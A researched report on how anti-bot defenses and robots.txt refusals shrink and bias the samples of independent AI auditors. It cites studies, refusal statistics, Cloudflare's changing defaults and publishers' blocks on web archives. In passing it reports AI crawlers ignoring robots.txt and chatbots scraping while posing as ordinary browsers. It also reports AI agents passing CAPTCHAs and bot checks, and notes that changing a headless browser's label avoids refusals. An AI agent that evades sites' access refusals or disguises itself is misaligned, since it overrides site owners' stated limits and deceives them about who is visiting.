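# How web bot-blocking and anti-scraping defenses affect independent AI auditing and evaluation

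## What AI auditors collect from the web, and how websites refuse bots

Independent AI auditing is the examination of AI systems by people whom the systems' owners neither employ nor choose, such as academic researchers, journalists and watchdog groups. Much of their evidence is on the web, usually too much to gather by hand, so they use software to collect it. A crawler is a program that visits web pages automatically, and scraping means extracting data from those pages. The usual research tool is a headless browser, a real browser such as Chrome that a program runs without a visible window.

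AI developers gather training data with much the same tools as auditors. Since 2023, a growing number of website owners have tried to keep those developers out, using barriers that mostly distinguish people from programs, or known programs from unknown ones. A doctoral student's crawler is an unknown program, and whether it gets in tends to depend on rules aimed at OpenAI or a price-scraping firm.

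### Four kinds of audit

Some auditors study the web data that developers use to train models. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) compared a 2020 and a 2025 release of FineWeb, a public training dataset filtered from the web archive Common Crawl. The share of text from outlets that a media-rating site scores high on factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. This comparison doesn't show how a model trained on the data would behave.

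Other auditors record what AI products do when the public uses them. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, wrote a program that prompted the 5,000 most popular apps in ChatGPT's store to fetch a page from the researchers' own server, then checked the server's logs to see which crawlers had requested it. Similarly, auditors studying a chatbot's answers about an election use software to ask it the same questions every day and save the replies and links.

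A third line of work measures AI-generated content on social platforms and its effects. To estimate how much synthetic video a platform recommends to teenagers, a researcher might open test accounts and have software scroll through their feeds and save whatever appears. The last line of work tests AI agents, which are programs that operate a browser to carry out a task. A tester might tell an agent to buy a refundable train ticket on a real operator's site and check whether it buys the right one. Because the agent is itself an automated visitor, a site that refuses bots can end the test before the tester has measured anything.

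### The barriers, in the order a visitor meets them

A compliant crawler first requests robots.txt, a public file in which a site's owner lists, by name, which crawlers may visit which pages. A file might allow Google's Googlebot everywhere, bar OpenAI's GPTBot, and keep all other crawlers out of one directory. An owner can allow one use and refuse another only if the crawler's operator has given each use its own name. OpenAI uses GPTBot for training data, OAI-SearchBot for its search index, and ChatGPT-User for fetching pages to answer a user's question. Google and Apple each use one crawler for both search and training, and also offer the names Google-Extended and Applebot-Extended. No crawler uses these names, but an owner can list them to refuse training while still allowing search.

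Compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. Liu and colleagues set up two websites with robots.txt files that barred AI crawlers, and logged visitors for six months. Nine AI crawlers visited without being prompted, and seven of them obeyed the file. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, read it and crawled anyway. The team also triggered 23 third-party fetchers inside ChatGPT apps, and 20 of them never requested the file.

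Beyond robots.txt, websites can enforce a refusal by blocking requests. Each request comes from a network address and includes a user agent, a line of text naming the browser or crawler. The web server can check both against a list and refuse the request with an error code. A content delivery network (CDN), a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai that serves other people's websites and often filters their visitors, can do the same. Anyone can set the user agent to any text, so it is weak evidence of a visitor's identity and even weaker evidence of their purpose. Addresses are harder to fake, and some operators publish the ranges their crawlers use, so a site can confirm that a visitor identified as GPTBot really comes from OpenAI. For other visitors, an address reveals little more than the network, which an auditor using a rented cloud server shares with the provider's other customers.

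A site can also send the visitor a script that checks which fonts and graphics hardware the browser reports, whether it carries traces of automation software, and how the mouse moves. Sites use such scripts to catch crawlers that give false names, but the scripts also catch headless browsers. Liu's team had to drop 15% of the 10,000 most popular sites because they blocked the team's test browser from the start, even though it posed as ordinary Chrome. These checks can reveal automation, but not the reason for it.

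If a website is unsure whether a visitor is a person, it may then show a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. ArtStation and Carbonmade, which host artists' portfolios, present this kind of challenge to every automated request. A correct answer shows at most that a person is present.

Computational puzzles don't test whether a visitor is human. Anubis, a free program popular with open-source projects, makes the visitor's browser search for a number that, when combined with a text from the site and run through a hash function, gives a result beginning with a set number of zeros. There is no known method faster than trying numbers one by one, so a puzzle that requires four hexadecimal zeros takes 16⁴, or 65,536, attempts on average. A reader's laptop finishes this quickly and keeps a pass for later pages, while a crawler that fetches millions of pages and discards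 its passes must solve a new puzzle each time. The puzzle treats an auditor collecting 500 pages the same as a person reading 500 pages, which arguably makes it the fairest of these barriers for auditors.

Some sites serve suspected bots fabricated pages instead of refusing them, and Cloudflare sells a product called Labyrinth that does this. For research, this is probably worse than an error code, because the invented text can enter a dataset with no sign that it is fake.

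Login walls and paywalls block content until a visitor signs in or pays. An account links visits to a name, or at least an email address, and comes with terms of service, so scraping may breach a contract. A subscription shows that somebody paid, usually at a price and on terms meant for one human reader. In either case, the site doesn't know why the person is reading unless it asks.

Pay-per-crawl is a paywall for crawlers, which Cloudflare began testing privately on 1 July 2025. A crawler that requests a page gets the error code 402, "payment required", and must pay for access. A year later Cloudflare changed to a model under which publishers are paid when their material contributes to an AI-generated answer. TechCentral.ie's *Cloudflare will start blocking AI crawlers by default on pages with adverts* (2026) explains the change by noting that a company can crawl an article once and use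 it a thousand times. Both versions are designed for visitors with a commercial use for the page. An auditor that doesn't use the page to answer people's questions would in principle owe nothing under the newer version, but might still be refused access.

### How many sites refuse

Two studies from 2025 counted the sites that bar AI crawlers in robots.txt. Liu and colleagues followed 40,455 consistently popular sites from October 2022 to October 2024. By the end, 12–14% of the largest sites and 8–10% of the rest fully barred at least one AI crawler by name, up from almost none. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti fetched the robots.txt files of the million most visited sites in September 2025 and found that 10.6% barred GPTBot from the whole site, 9.1% barred Anthropic's ClaudeBot and 9.5% barred Common Crawl's crawler. Since 4.0% barred even Googlebot, some of these owners presumably want no crawlers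 at all.

Individual groups of sites differed widely from the averages. GPTBot was barred by 25.2% of the top thousand sites, 34.2% of 3,668 news outlets, and 4.0% of shopping sites. Among the news outlets, 55.4% of those rated high on factual reporting barred it, compared with 3.7% of those rated low.

However, Liu's team found 484 sites that had removed their restrictions on GPTBot by October 2024. Many belonged to publishers that had sold OpenAI a licence.

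An auditor who obeys robots.txt loses less to these rules than one would expect from the numbers. A research crawler that uses its own name falls under the catch-all rule for crawlers not listed in the file, and fewer than 2% of the sites in Liu's sample used that rule to block all crawlers. The indirect loss is larger, because many audits use Common Crawl's archive and therefore lack the pages it is missing.

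Enforced blocking is harder to count, and robots.txt is a poor indicator of it. Liu's team visited the top 10,000 sites with a browser identified as Chrome, then again with the same browser under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. Of these sites, 1,433 (14%) admitted the browser as Chrome but blocked it under the crawlers' names. Only 35 of the 1,433 named those crawlers in robots.txt. Liu's team treats 14% as a minimum because it excluded sites that blocked the browser regardless of name, and because a user-agent test cannot detect blocking by IP address.

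### Cloudflare's defaults

Cloudflare's settings matter because it sits in front of roughly a fifth of the web and many customers presumably never change a default. It introduced a one-click block on AI crawlers in 2024. That October, Liu's team could determine the setting for 1,875 popular sites on its network, and 107 (5.7%) had switched it on. By July 2025, more than a million customers had done so, according to Cloudflare (2025). In September 2026, 17% of its sites blocked AI training and under 1% blocked search, according to *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026). These figures have different denominators and don't form a proper series, but they clearly point to more blocking of AI crawlers.

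Under a change announced on 1 July 2025, Cloudflare began asking the owner of every new domain, at sign-up, whether to allow AI crawlers. The change became known as a default block, but existing customers kept their settings. The block covered crawlers that only collect training data and some unverified bots that behave like them. It did not cover crawlers that serve both training and search, according to Cloudflare's documentation page *Block AI Bots*.

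Cloudflare changed the defaults of 15 September 2026 between announcing them and applying them. Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* set out the first plan on 1 July. It divided AI traffic into Search (building an index), Training, and Agent (software that acts for a person in real time). New domains would block Training and Agent on pages that display ads, because Cloudflare took an ad as a sign that a page was meant for people. Crawlers with two purposes would fall under the stricter rule, so an owner who refused training would also block Googlebot and lose their place in Google's search results. eWeek's *Deadline Set* (2026) added that the plan also covered free-tier users who had never changed their settings and existing customers' new sites.

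On 21 August the company scaled back its plan. In *Say it once*, Lee announced that new customers who tick a box saying they earn money from ads would start with a restriction called Disallow for Training, and all other new customers would start with no blocks. The post mentions no default block on agents. All it says about existing customers is that those with an older robots.txt service would get a prompt to confirm their preferences.

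| Default | Domains it covers | Crawlers it stops | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | New domains, if the owner declines AI crawlers at sign-up | Training-only crawlers and similar unverified bots | Whole domain |
| 15 September 2026, as first planned | New domains, plus free-tier domains with untouched settings | Training and Agent crawlers, including Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot | Pages with ads |
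| 15 September 2026, as revised | New domains whose owners declare ad income | Training crawlers, except "accountable" ones that also serve search | Whole domain |
| 15 September 2026, as revised | All other new domains | None | None |

Cloudflare's Disallow option adds a no-training rule to the site's robots.txt and blocks training-only crawlers, including those of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot can still fetch the page, and the owner relies on their operators to honour the rule. Microsoft does not yet support it and is targeting early 2027. Owners who want certainty can choose Block, which since 15 September has also stopped Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot. According to Rijo, Cloudflare converted customers' existing training blocks into the robots.txt rule, so those customers did not automatically lose the search traffic that the July plan had put at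 risk.

None of the three categories fits an auditor's crawler. Lee and Becker list eleven kinds of bot behaviour, including ad verification and feed fetching, but not research. The closest is "Data Collection", which also covers price scrapers and competitive intelligence. They also write that Cloudflare's bot protection still blocks unverified bots by default, whatever the site owner has chosen about AI. To get a bot verified, its operator must show that the bot represents itself honestly and does not abuse its access. They concede that a system built on such trust may not serve users who need to stay anonymous, and a fair number of auditors do.

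### Why owners block

Websites have a commercial reason to block AI crawlers. They let search engines copy their pages because search engines sent back readers, whose visits brought in advertising revenue. An AI product that answers the question itself gives readers less reason to visit the site. PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026) reports that Cloudflare measured between 118 and nearly 50,000 page fetches for each visitor that an AI operator sent back. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers, so it has an interest in these figures. The ratios show that AI crawling brings sites very few visitors for the pages it fetches, but not how many readers the sites have lost.

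Blocking may not win the readers back either. The same article cites research from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School in which news publishers that barred AI crawlers in robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. Site owners therefore have a strong complaint about unpaid use, but a much weaker claim that blocking restores income. Many owners care about unpaid use regardless. Of the 203 artists whom Liu and colleagues surveyed, over 97% wanted a way to block crawlers, although the team recruited through artists' own networks, where opposition to AI may be stronger than elsewhere.

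Server load gives websites a reason to block bots that is separate from copyright and advertising. Bots made up 57.4% of requests for web pages across Cloudflare's network in early June 2026, PPC Land reports, and crawlers with a training purpose alone accounted for 50.6%. Cultural institutions are hit hard because they have large catalogues and small budgets. For the 2025 report *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?*, Michael Weinberg surveyed 43 museums, libraries, archives and similar bodies for the GLAM-E Lab, a university group that works on open access to collections. Thirty-nine had seen a recent rise in traffic, and 27 of those attributed it to bots gathering AI training data. Some noticed only when the traffic took their collections offline. The sample is small, and the institutions often had to guess whose bots they were.

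The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, explained the mechanism in the same year. Human readers mostly visit popular pages, which a server can keep ready in a cache. Crawlers request everything, including pages nobody has opened for months, and those pages have to come from the central servers. Bots produced about 35% of Wikimedia's page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. A library in that position has good reason to slow down all bots, because an auditor's crawler that requests the whole catalogue costs as much per page to serve as any other crawler.

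Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, endorsed Cloudflare's 2025 default in a statement that included researchers, along with AI companies and search engines, among those who must be who they say they are. Chris Richmond of the fact-checking site Snopes feared that most premium publishers would require subscriptions if AI kept reducing their traffic. That would also hurt auditors, because a paywall keeps out far more of them than a line in robots.txt does.

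### What to ask of each case

When a site refuses an auditor, it helps to know who set up the barrier and why, because it may not have been the site's owner. Four of the eight hosting services most popular with the artists in Liu's study gave customers no way to edit robots.txt, so a rule on one of those sites reflects the host's opinion, if it reflects anyone's.

When websites refuse an auditor's tools, the auditor may lose a few pages, a whole category of sites, an account or an entire test. Sample loss is the part of an intended sample that a study never observes because of such refusals. Which sites are missing matters more than how many. Accurate news outlets bar AI crawlers many times more often than unreliable ones do, so a dataset subject to those refusals over-represents unreliable outlets, even if the rest of it is compiled carefully.

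How a website refuses a bot affects whether readers can see the loss from blocking in a study's results. Researchers can count error codes and publish the count. A decoy page produces no error code, and when an agent gives up at a CAPTCHA, the failure can look like a lack of ability.

A site owner can admit a crawler with one line in robots.txt or a custom rule at the CDN, but only if someone at the site reads the emailed request. A study of 10,000 sites would need 10,000 such emails, or one decision by a company like Cloudflare. When the barrier protects an AI company's own product, the company being audited decides whether to make an exception.

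## A test of 10,000 websites: how often a researcher's browser is refused

Liu's team left out the sites that blocked its test browser from the start, so its study gives little indication of how many sites block other researchers. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026), computer scientists at the University of Bamberg, measured this directly in *Detecting Bot Detection*. They sent automated browsers to the home pages of 10,000 of the most popular websites and counted the refusals. They used standard research software with its default settings and did nothing to hide the automation.

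Between 27 February and 2 March 2026, the team visited each site four times, using Chromium (the open-source browser underlying Chrome) and Firefox, each once with a visible window and once without one ("headless"). All visits came from one data center in Nuremberg. The team changed its network address after every 1,000 sites but used the same address for all four visits to any one site, so a bad address could not explain a difference between browsers. A visit counted as refused if the site returned error code 403 ("forbidden"), 429 ("too many requests") or 503 ("service unavailable").

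Of the 10,000 sites, 1,521 (15.2%) refused headless Chromium, compared with 7.2% for Chromium with a window and 6.8% for Firefox with or without a window. The 10,000 includes over 2,000 sites per browser that failed for technical reasons, such as a dead address. Among the 7,071 sites that either loaded in headless Chromium or refused it, 21.5% refused, which is closer to the share an auditor would lose from a list of working websites.

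### What triggers the refusal

Of the 6,936 sites that responded to Chromium in both modes, 772 refused only the headless version and 14 refused only the version with a window. For Firefox, the numbers were 15 and 12. Running headless therefore made a large difference for Chromium and hardly any for Firefox. Headless Chromium includes the word "HeadlessChrome" in the information it sends with each request, and Firefox has no equivalent label, which probably explains the difference.

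On 3 March the team tested this explanation by revisiting 798 sites that had sent a 403 error only to headless Chromium. They used the same browser but changed its declared identity to ordinary Chrome. Of the 784 sites that responded, 590 (75%) now loaded and 194 still refused. The program and the kind of network were the same as before, so the declared identity almost certainly caused the refusals at those 590 sites. The team doesn't report a second visit with the identity unchanged, which would have shown how many sites would have loaded anyway. Probably few would have, because 14 sites had refused only the browser with a window, and that number would have been much higher if refusals came and went by chance.

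Without its label, headless Chromium would have been refused by 590 fewer sites, or 931 instead of 1,521. Its refusal rate would have been about 9%, not far above the other browsers. The other 194 sites must have relied on something else, such as scripts that examine the browser or details of how it sets up an encrypted connection.

An error code can have causes other than bot detection, so the team examined the 1,554 sites that refused at least one of the four browsers. At 919 of them (59%), the error page carried the signature of a known bot-detection product, most often Cloudflare's. Another 353 (23%) had no signature but treated the four browsers differently, which a broken server or a block on German visitors would not normally do. From these two groups, the team estimates that bot detection causes 82% of refusals. The remaining 282 sites refused every browser that got a response. Some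 of these may block all data-center addresses, a crude form of bot detection, so 82% could be slightly low. The distinction makes little difference to a researcher, who can't load these sites either way.

Detection was also much more common than refusal. Of the 7,944 sites where the team could record what scripts did, 46% checked for at least one browser property whose only use is to reveal automation. Most of these sites evidently let the browser in anyway. Refusals could rise quickly if site owners decided to act on what the scripts already detect.

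### Refusals by content delivery network

A site's popularity had almost no bearing on whether it refused. The company that served it mattered much more. Gundelach's team looked up each site's network address and found who operated it:

| Network operator | Sites in the test | Refused at least one browser | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 2,128 | 788 | 37.0% |
| Akamai | 417 | 110 | 26.4% |
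| Amazon | 1,720 | 280 | 16.3% |
| Fastly | 321 | 50 | 15.6% |
| Microsoft | 162 | 24 | 14.8% |
| Google | 531 | 27 | 5.1% |
| All 10,000 sites | 10,000 | 1,554 | 15.5% |

Cloudflare served about a fifth of the sites and half of those that refused a browser. Its free plans include bot detection by default, whereas Amazon's customers have to opt in and pay for it. A site counts as refusing if it refused any of the four browsers, so the rates mostly reflect refusals of headless Chromium. A researcher using Firefox should expect lower rates.

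Akamai's refusals are harder to recognize. At 103 of the 110 sites where Akamai refused access, the error page didn't name a bot-detection product, so a researcher could easily record it as a server fault.

### Other measurements, and other conditions

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment yet. The nearest earlier study, by Vastel and colleagues in 2020, found that 2.9% of 10,000 popular sites blocked crawlers using headless Chromium, according to Gundelach and colleagues. The two teams used different site lists and definitions of blocking, but the rise from 2.9% to 15.2% is probably too large for those differences to explain fully.

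DataDome, a company that sells bot protection, later sent ten kinds of test bot to 21,491 sites, and 65.3% let all ten through (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). DataDome has a commercial interest in showing that sites are unprotected, but its result fits the Bamberg one reasonably well, since both imply that most popular sites admit most automated visitors.

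A researcher working from a university might lose fewer sites than the Bamberg team did from a data center. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, set up test websites behind various defenses and visited them from university addresses. Cloudflare's free bot protection let even the simplest scripts through, apparently because it acts only on traffic from known data centers. On the other hand, Gundelach's team opened only home pages, and login pages or search results may be better guarded. Their test also predates Cloudflare's September 2026 defaults for AI crawlers, though it isn't clear that these changed anything for a research browser.

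### How much a refusal can change a result

Gundelach and colleagues counted missing sites but did not measure how losing them changes a study's findings, and none of their outcomes was an AI audit. One can still calculate the largest error the missing sites could cause.

Suppose an auditor wants to know what share of popular websites publish AI-written text. Headless Chromium loads 5,550 sites, 25% of which do, and another 1,521 refuse. If none of the refusing sites publish such text, the true share among the 7,071 is 19.6%. If all of them do, it is 41.1%. These two figures are the worst-case bounds. More generally, if a proportion *r* of sites refuse, and a proportion *p* of the loaded sites have the trait, then:

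(1 − *r*) × *p* ≤ true share ≤ (1 − *r*) × *p* + *r*

The bounds are always *r* apart, here 21.5 percentage points, whatever the trait and however many sites the auditor visits. With headless Firefox, 6,462 sites loaded and 678 refused, so the same 25% would give bounds of 22.6% and 32.1%. Switching to Firefox would more than halve the gap. The true share is unlikely to be at either bound, but an auditor needs some evidence about the refusing sites to say where it is.

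Stratified sampling is a standard way to handle uneven samples like this one. The researcher divides the population into groups, samples each group separately and weights the results by the group's true size. If too few Cloudflare sites load, for instance, the researcher could add more of them or give extra weight to those that did load. Gundelach's team argues that this can't work because researchers don't know which CDN a site uses before they crawl it. That seems wrong, or at least overstated, because the team itself identified the CDNs by looking up addresses, which anyone can do before a crawl.

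The more serious problem is that the extra Cloudflare sites would again be ones that admit bots. These may differ from the sites that refuse, for example because their owners have less content worth protecting. If 37% of a study's Cloudflare sites refuse and 25% of the others have the trait being measured, the share of all its Cloudflare sites with the trait could be anywhere from 16% to 53%. Adding another thousand Cloudflare sites wouldn't narrow that range if 37% of those refused too. Weighting corrects for having too few Cloudflare sites, but it relies on the refusing sites being similar to the rest.

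A small amount of manual work would help more. Suppose people opened 200 of the 1,521 refusing sites, chosen at random, and found AI-written text on 60 of them. The estimate for all 7,071 sites would be 26.1%, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. At two minutes per site, checking the 200 sites would take one person about a day. Manual checking gets harder if the trait only shows up after hours of browsing, or if the audit has to run every day.

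Refusals have already changed at least one published figure about AI. AnswerIndex, a small publisher, requested robots.txt from 10,000 popular sites on 25 November for its *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026). It obtained the file from 6,368 sites, and 715 others refused the request. AnswerIndex first counted those 715 as barring every AI crawler, and reported that 25.2% of sites barred OpenAI's GPTBot. Four days later it issued a correction, because the robots.txt standard lets a crawler treat a site that refuses the request in this way as unrestricted. Without the 715 sites, the share fell from 25.2% to 16.8% for GPTBot and from 16.2% to 6.7% for OpenAI's search crawler.

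The first GPTBot figure is an upper bound, since it assumes that every site that refused to show its robots.txt file also barred GPTBot. The lower bound is 15.1%. A site that refuses an unfamiliar program might well show the file to GPTBot, so the true figure could be anywhere between the two. Others can work out this range only because AnswerIndex published the number of refusals.

### Few studies report refusals

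Most web studies don't report how often websites blocked their browsers. Gundelach and colleagues surveyed 81 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at leading conferences on security, privacy and web measurement. Every study had used automated browsers to visit multiple websites. Of these papers, 83% never mention blocking, 5% report how often it happened, and the rest mention it but give no usable number. The second author independently recoded 20 of the papers and disagreed on 6% of the ratings.

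If a paper doesn't mention blocking, it may be that no site refused, that the researchers didn't check, or that they dropped the refusing sites without saying so. Papers often omit other details that would help a reader guess which. For example, 47% don't say whether the browser was headless, which for Chromium could mean losing 15% of the sites rather than 7%. The survey covered security and privacy research, so reporting may be better or worse in AI audits.

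The team recommends that authors report their browser and its mode, the refusal rate, the mix of CDNs in the sample, and any steps they took to avoid detection. This would fit in a short paragraph and take most authors very little effort, though a high refusal rate could be embarrassing to report.

### Pages that load without everything on them

A count of error codes still misses pages that load but behave differently for a bot. *Beyond the Crawl* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Bilogrevic, 2025) looked for such differences by comparing how websites fingerprint a crawler's browser and people's browsers. In browser fingerprinting, a website's scripts collect details of a visitor's device to recognize it later. In the summer of 2024, 30 paid participants browsed 3,000 popular websites with an extension that recorded what the scripts did. The researchers then sent an automated browser to the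 same 14,895 pages.

The participants encountered fingerprinting on 471 websites, and the crawler missed it on 211 of them (45%). An error count would pick up only 15 of those 211, where the crawler's visit failed. On another 135, the home page loaded normally for the crawler, but the fingerprinting scripts didn't run. The other 61 fingerprinted visitors only on login or inner pages.

To find out why, the researchers checked 11 of the 135 home pages by hand. Five ran bot detection after the page had loaded, and four waited for the visitor to accept cookies. They couldn't explain the other two. The crawler never accepted cookies, by design, so bot detection accounts for only part of the 45%, and 11 pages are too few to estimate how much. The participants' extension also missed some scripts because of a fault, so the crawler may have missed more sites than the researchers counted.

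Fingerprinting scripts are a special case because many of them are designed to collect information about the visitor. An article's text is presumably less likely to change when the visitor is a bot. But personalized content that auditors study, such as recommendations or ads, could also change for a bot, and the auditors' logs would still show a successful visit.

### Whom the defenses stop

If defenses block honest visitors more often than determined ones, site owners lose auditors without keeping scrapers out. Several studies offer evidence on whether this happens, but none tests it directly.

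*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) tested which bots obey robots.txt by putting increasingly strict versions of the file on a busy university website in early 2025. The strictest version disallowed the entire site for all but eight bots. The team scored each bot by the share of its requests that went to robots.txt, the only file it was still allowed to fetch, so a fully obedient bot scored 1. GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot scored 1, PerplexityBot 0.202 and ByteDance's Bytespider 0.028.

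Academic crawlers were not reliably better behaved. The crawler of Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, scored 1, but one from Riga Technical University scored 0.045. Headless browsers, the tool most web researchers use, scored 0.011 as a group. That group probably includes many commercial scrapers, but a site owner who saw such logs would have some reason to distrust headless browsers.

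Newer figures suggest that AI companies' bots obey robots.txt less often than GPTBot's perfect score implies, but the figures come from TollBit, which charges bots for access to websites. According to TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025), 13.26% of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, four times the earlier rate. Digiday reports that the share was 30% by the fourth quarter. For the first half of 2026, TollBit found that about 15% of the AI page-fetching agents it identified in Europe reached pages that sites had disallowed, according to PPC Land (2026). The 2026 figure covers only bots that fetch pages to answer a user's question, so it doesn't show that behavior improved. OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to its own bot of this kind (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*).

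The best comparison of tools against enforced barriers is by Fayolle and colleagues, who sent simple scripts, automated browsers and AI agents to the same set of test websites. Some of their results:

| Visitor | robots.txt or name filter | Google's reCAPTCHA v3 | Prosopo CAPTCHA | Anubis puzzle | Cloudflare Turnstile | Cloudflare's free bot protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrapy (scraping software) | stopped | stopped | stopped | stopped | stopped | passed |
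| cURL and wget (simple download tools) | passed | stopped | stopped | stopped | stopped | passed |
| Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer (automated browsers) | passed | passed | stopped | passed | stopped | passed |
| ChatGPT Agent | passed | passed | passed | passed | stopped | passed |
| OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome (AI agents, on Claude Sonnet 4.5) | passed | passed | passed | passed | passed | passed |

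Scrapy did worst on the first test because it is the only simple tool that reads robots.txt by default, and it stopped when the file disallowed access. The automated browsers, the usual research tools, failed at two of the barriers because they couldn't complete challenges they weren't programmed for. Two AI agents running on a model from 2025 passed everything, and newer models can presumably do at least as well.

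Some AI products also collect pages without identifying themselves. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites that showed slightly different facts to each visiting program, then asked chatbots about the sites. Six of 18 chatbots repeated facts that the sites had shown only to visitors presenting themselves as ordinary browsers. It isn't certain whether the chatbot companies sent those visitors or bought the data from someone else. The researchers had to question some of the chatbots by hand, often because the chatbots' own websites blocked automated use.

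Visitors that try to evade detection don't always succeed, however. For *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) bought visits to their own test site from 20 services that advertise realistic traffic. Dishonest publishers use such traffic to inflate their advertising income. Of 507,080 requests in late 2023, 44.56% evaded DataDome's detector and 52.93% evaded another detector, BotD (the paper's abstract swaps the two figures). The share that evaded DataDome ranged from under 3% for one service to 97% for another. When Fayolle's team switched on the stealth modes of two AI agents, Google's reCAPTCHA began to stop them, partly because the changes made the browsers' details inconsistent.

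These evasion rates and the Bamberg results don't show whether commercial bots fare worse than researchers. Detectors caught about half of the purchased visits, while only 7–15% of popular sites refused a research browser. But two detectors checked every purchased visit, and many of the 10,000 sites may have had none. A fair comparison would require sending both kinds of visitor to the same live websites.

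The existing evidence supports the narrower claim that the same program gets into fewer sites if it identifies itself as automated. In the Bamberg experiment, accurately labeling a browser as automated was enough for 590 sites to refuse it, and Scrapy lost access to Fayolle's first test site only because it obeyed robots.txt. An auditor who labels their program accurately and obeys robots.txt will usually end up with a smaller sample than one who does neither.

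## News publishers shut out the Internet Archive and Common Crawl

When a website blocks an auditor's browser, the auditor can look for a saved copy of the page, usually in one of two nonprofit archives. The Internet Archive has collected web pages since 1996, and readers can look them up by address and date in its Wayback Machine. The collection has passed a trillion pages, according to the Internet Archive's *Keep the News in the Wayback Machine* (2026). Common Crawl has collected pages since 2008 and publishes them as bulk files for programs to process.

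The Internet Archive and Common Crawl both use crawlers, so sites can block them too. A growing number of news publishers do this, mostly to keep their articles away from AI developers.

### What auditors use the archives for

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) used the Internet Archive's old copies of robots.txt files to trace when news sites began barring AI crawlers. Artificial Wasteland's *When the Wall Went Up* applied the same method to 90 sites that refused its own crawler in September 2026. For 55 of them, the Archive had one copy of robots.txt that admitted the crawler and a later copy that refused it, so the change must have come in between. An auditor can date such a change only to the interval between the two copies, which was 4.1 days at the median and almost four years at the longest.

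Common Crawl gives auditors a partial view of training data that developers keep private. Filtered versions of it made up over 80% of the training text of GPT-3 and Meta's Llama, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti. An auditor can still check whether a given page was in the crawls available for training these older models, but a match doesn't prove that the developer kept the page after filtering.

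Auditors also search these archives for leaked benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A model trained on the answers will score higher than its ability warrants. The auditor searches for long strings of words from the questions in a crawl made before the model's training ended. If there are matches, the auditor can compare the model's scores on the matched questions with its scores on the rest. Finding no match is weaker evidence, since the developer may have collected the text some other way.

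### The blocks on the Internet Archive

Reddit barred the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine in August 2025 over concerns about AI scraping, which Fortune (2026) treats as a precedent for newspapers' later restrictions. On 28 January 2026, Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, reported that the Guardian, the New York Times, the Financial Times and many papers owned by USA Today Co. were blocking or limiting the Internet Archive (summarized in *The Weekly Wrap*, 2026).

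The reporters checked the robots.txt files of 1,167 news websites for four crawler names associated with the Internet Archive, and 241 sites barred at least one of them. About 80% of those sites belonged to USA Today Co., so one company's policy accounts for roughly 190 of them.

In May the same reporters published a new count in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026). They found 382 news sites barring the Archive, 342 of them local. The great majority were in the United States, and many belonged to five of the country's seven largest local newspaper owners. The rise from 241 to 382 overstates how fast the practice spread, by an unknown amount, because the reporters had also started to check sites outside the original database and had added the Archive's Heritrix crawler to the list of crawlers they looked for.

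Some of these entries may not block anything. Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, told Deck and Tameez that it doesn't use a crawler called "ia_archiver-web.archive.org". They still counted the name because publishers bar it believing it belongs to the Archive. Knibbs (2026), in *The Internet’s Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril*, cites a finding by the company Originality AI that 23 major news sites block "ia_archiverbot", but Graham says the Wayback Machine doesn't use that name either. The entire count may therefore show only that those sites intended to block the Archive.

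The Internet Archive has been negotiating with publishers since at least February. It says in its *FAQ* on the dispute, last updated on 26 June 2026, that it works with them on their concerns, but it names no publisher that has lifted a block.

### Requests, enforced blocks and hidden copies

Publishers limit the Archive in different ways, and the headline counts cover only robots.txt. A robots.txt entry is a request, so the 382 sites have asked the Archive not to crawl them. Nobody has published how many of their pages the Archive stopped saving.

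The New York Times uses technical measures to enforce its refusal to let the Internet Archive access its site, according to *Blocking the Internet Archive Won’t Stop AI* (2026) by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. The Financial Times doesn't single out the Archive but blocks all bots from its paywalled articles, according to Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*.

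Knibbs reports that the Guardian still lets the Internet Archive crawl its site but keeps its articles out of the Archive's API, which programs use to request data, and out of the Wayback Machine's public pages.

An auditor looking for an article today may find nothing in any of these cases, but some articles could become available later. The Archive presumably still holds the Guardian's articles and could open them to researchers if the Guardian agreed. If the Archive never saved the original version of a New York Times article and an editor has since changed it, no later agreement can bring back the original wording.

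### Refusals of Common Crawl

In 2025, 9.5% of the million most visited websites barred Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, compared with between 40% and 50% of news sites with a good reputation for accuracy, according to Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues. CCBot obeys robots.txt, so one line in the file is enough to keep a site out of future releases.

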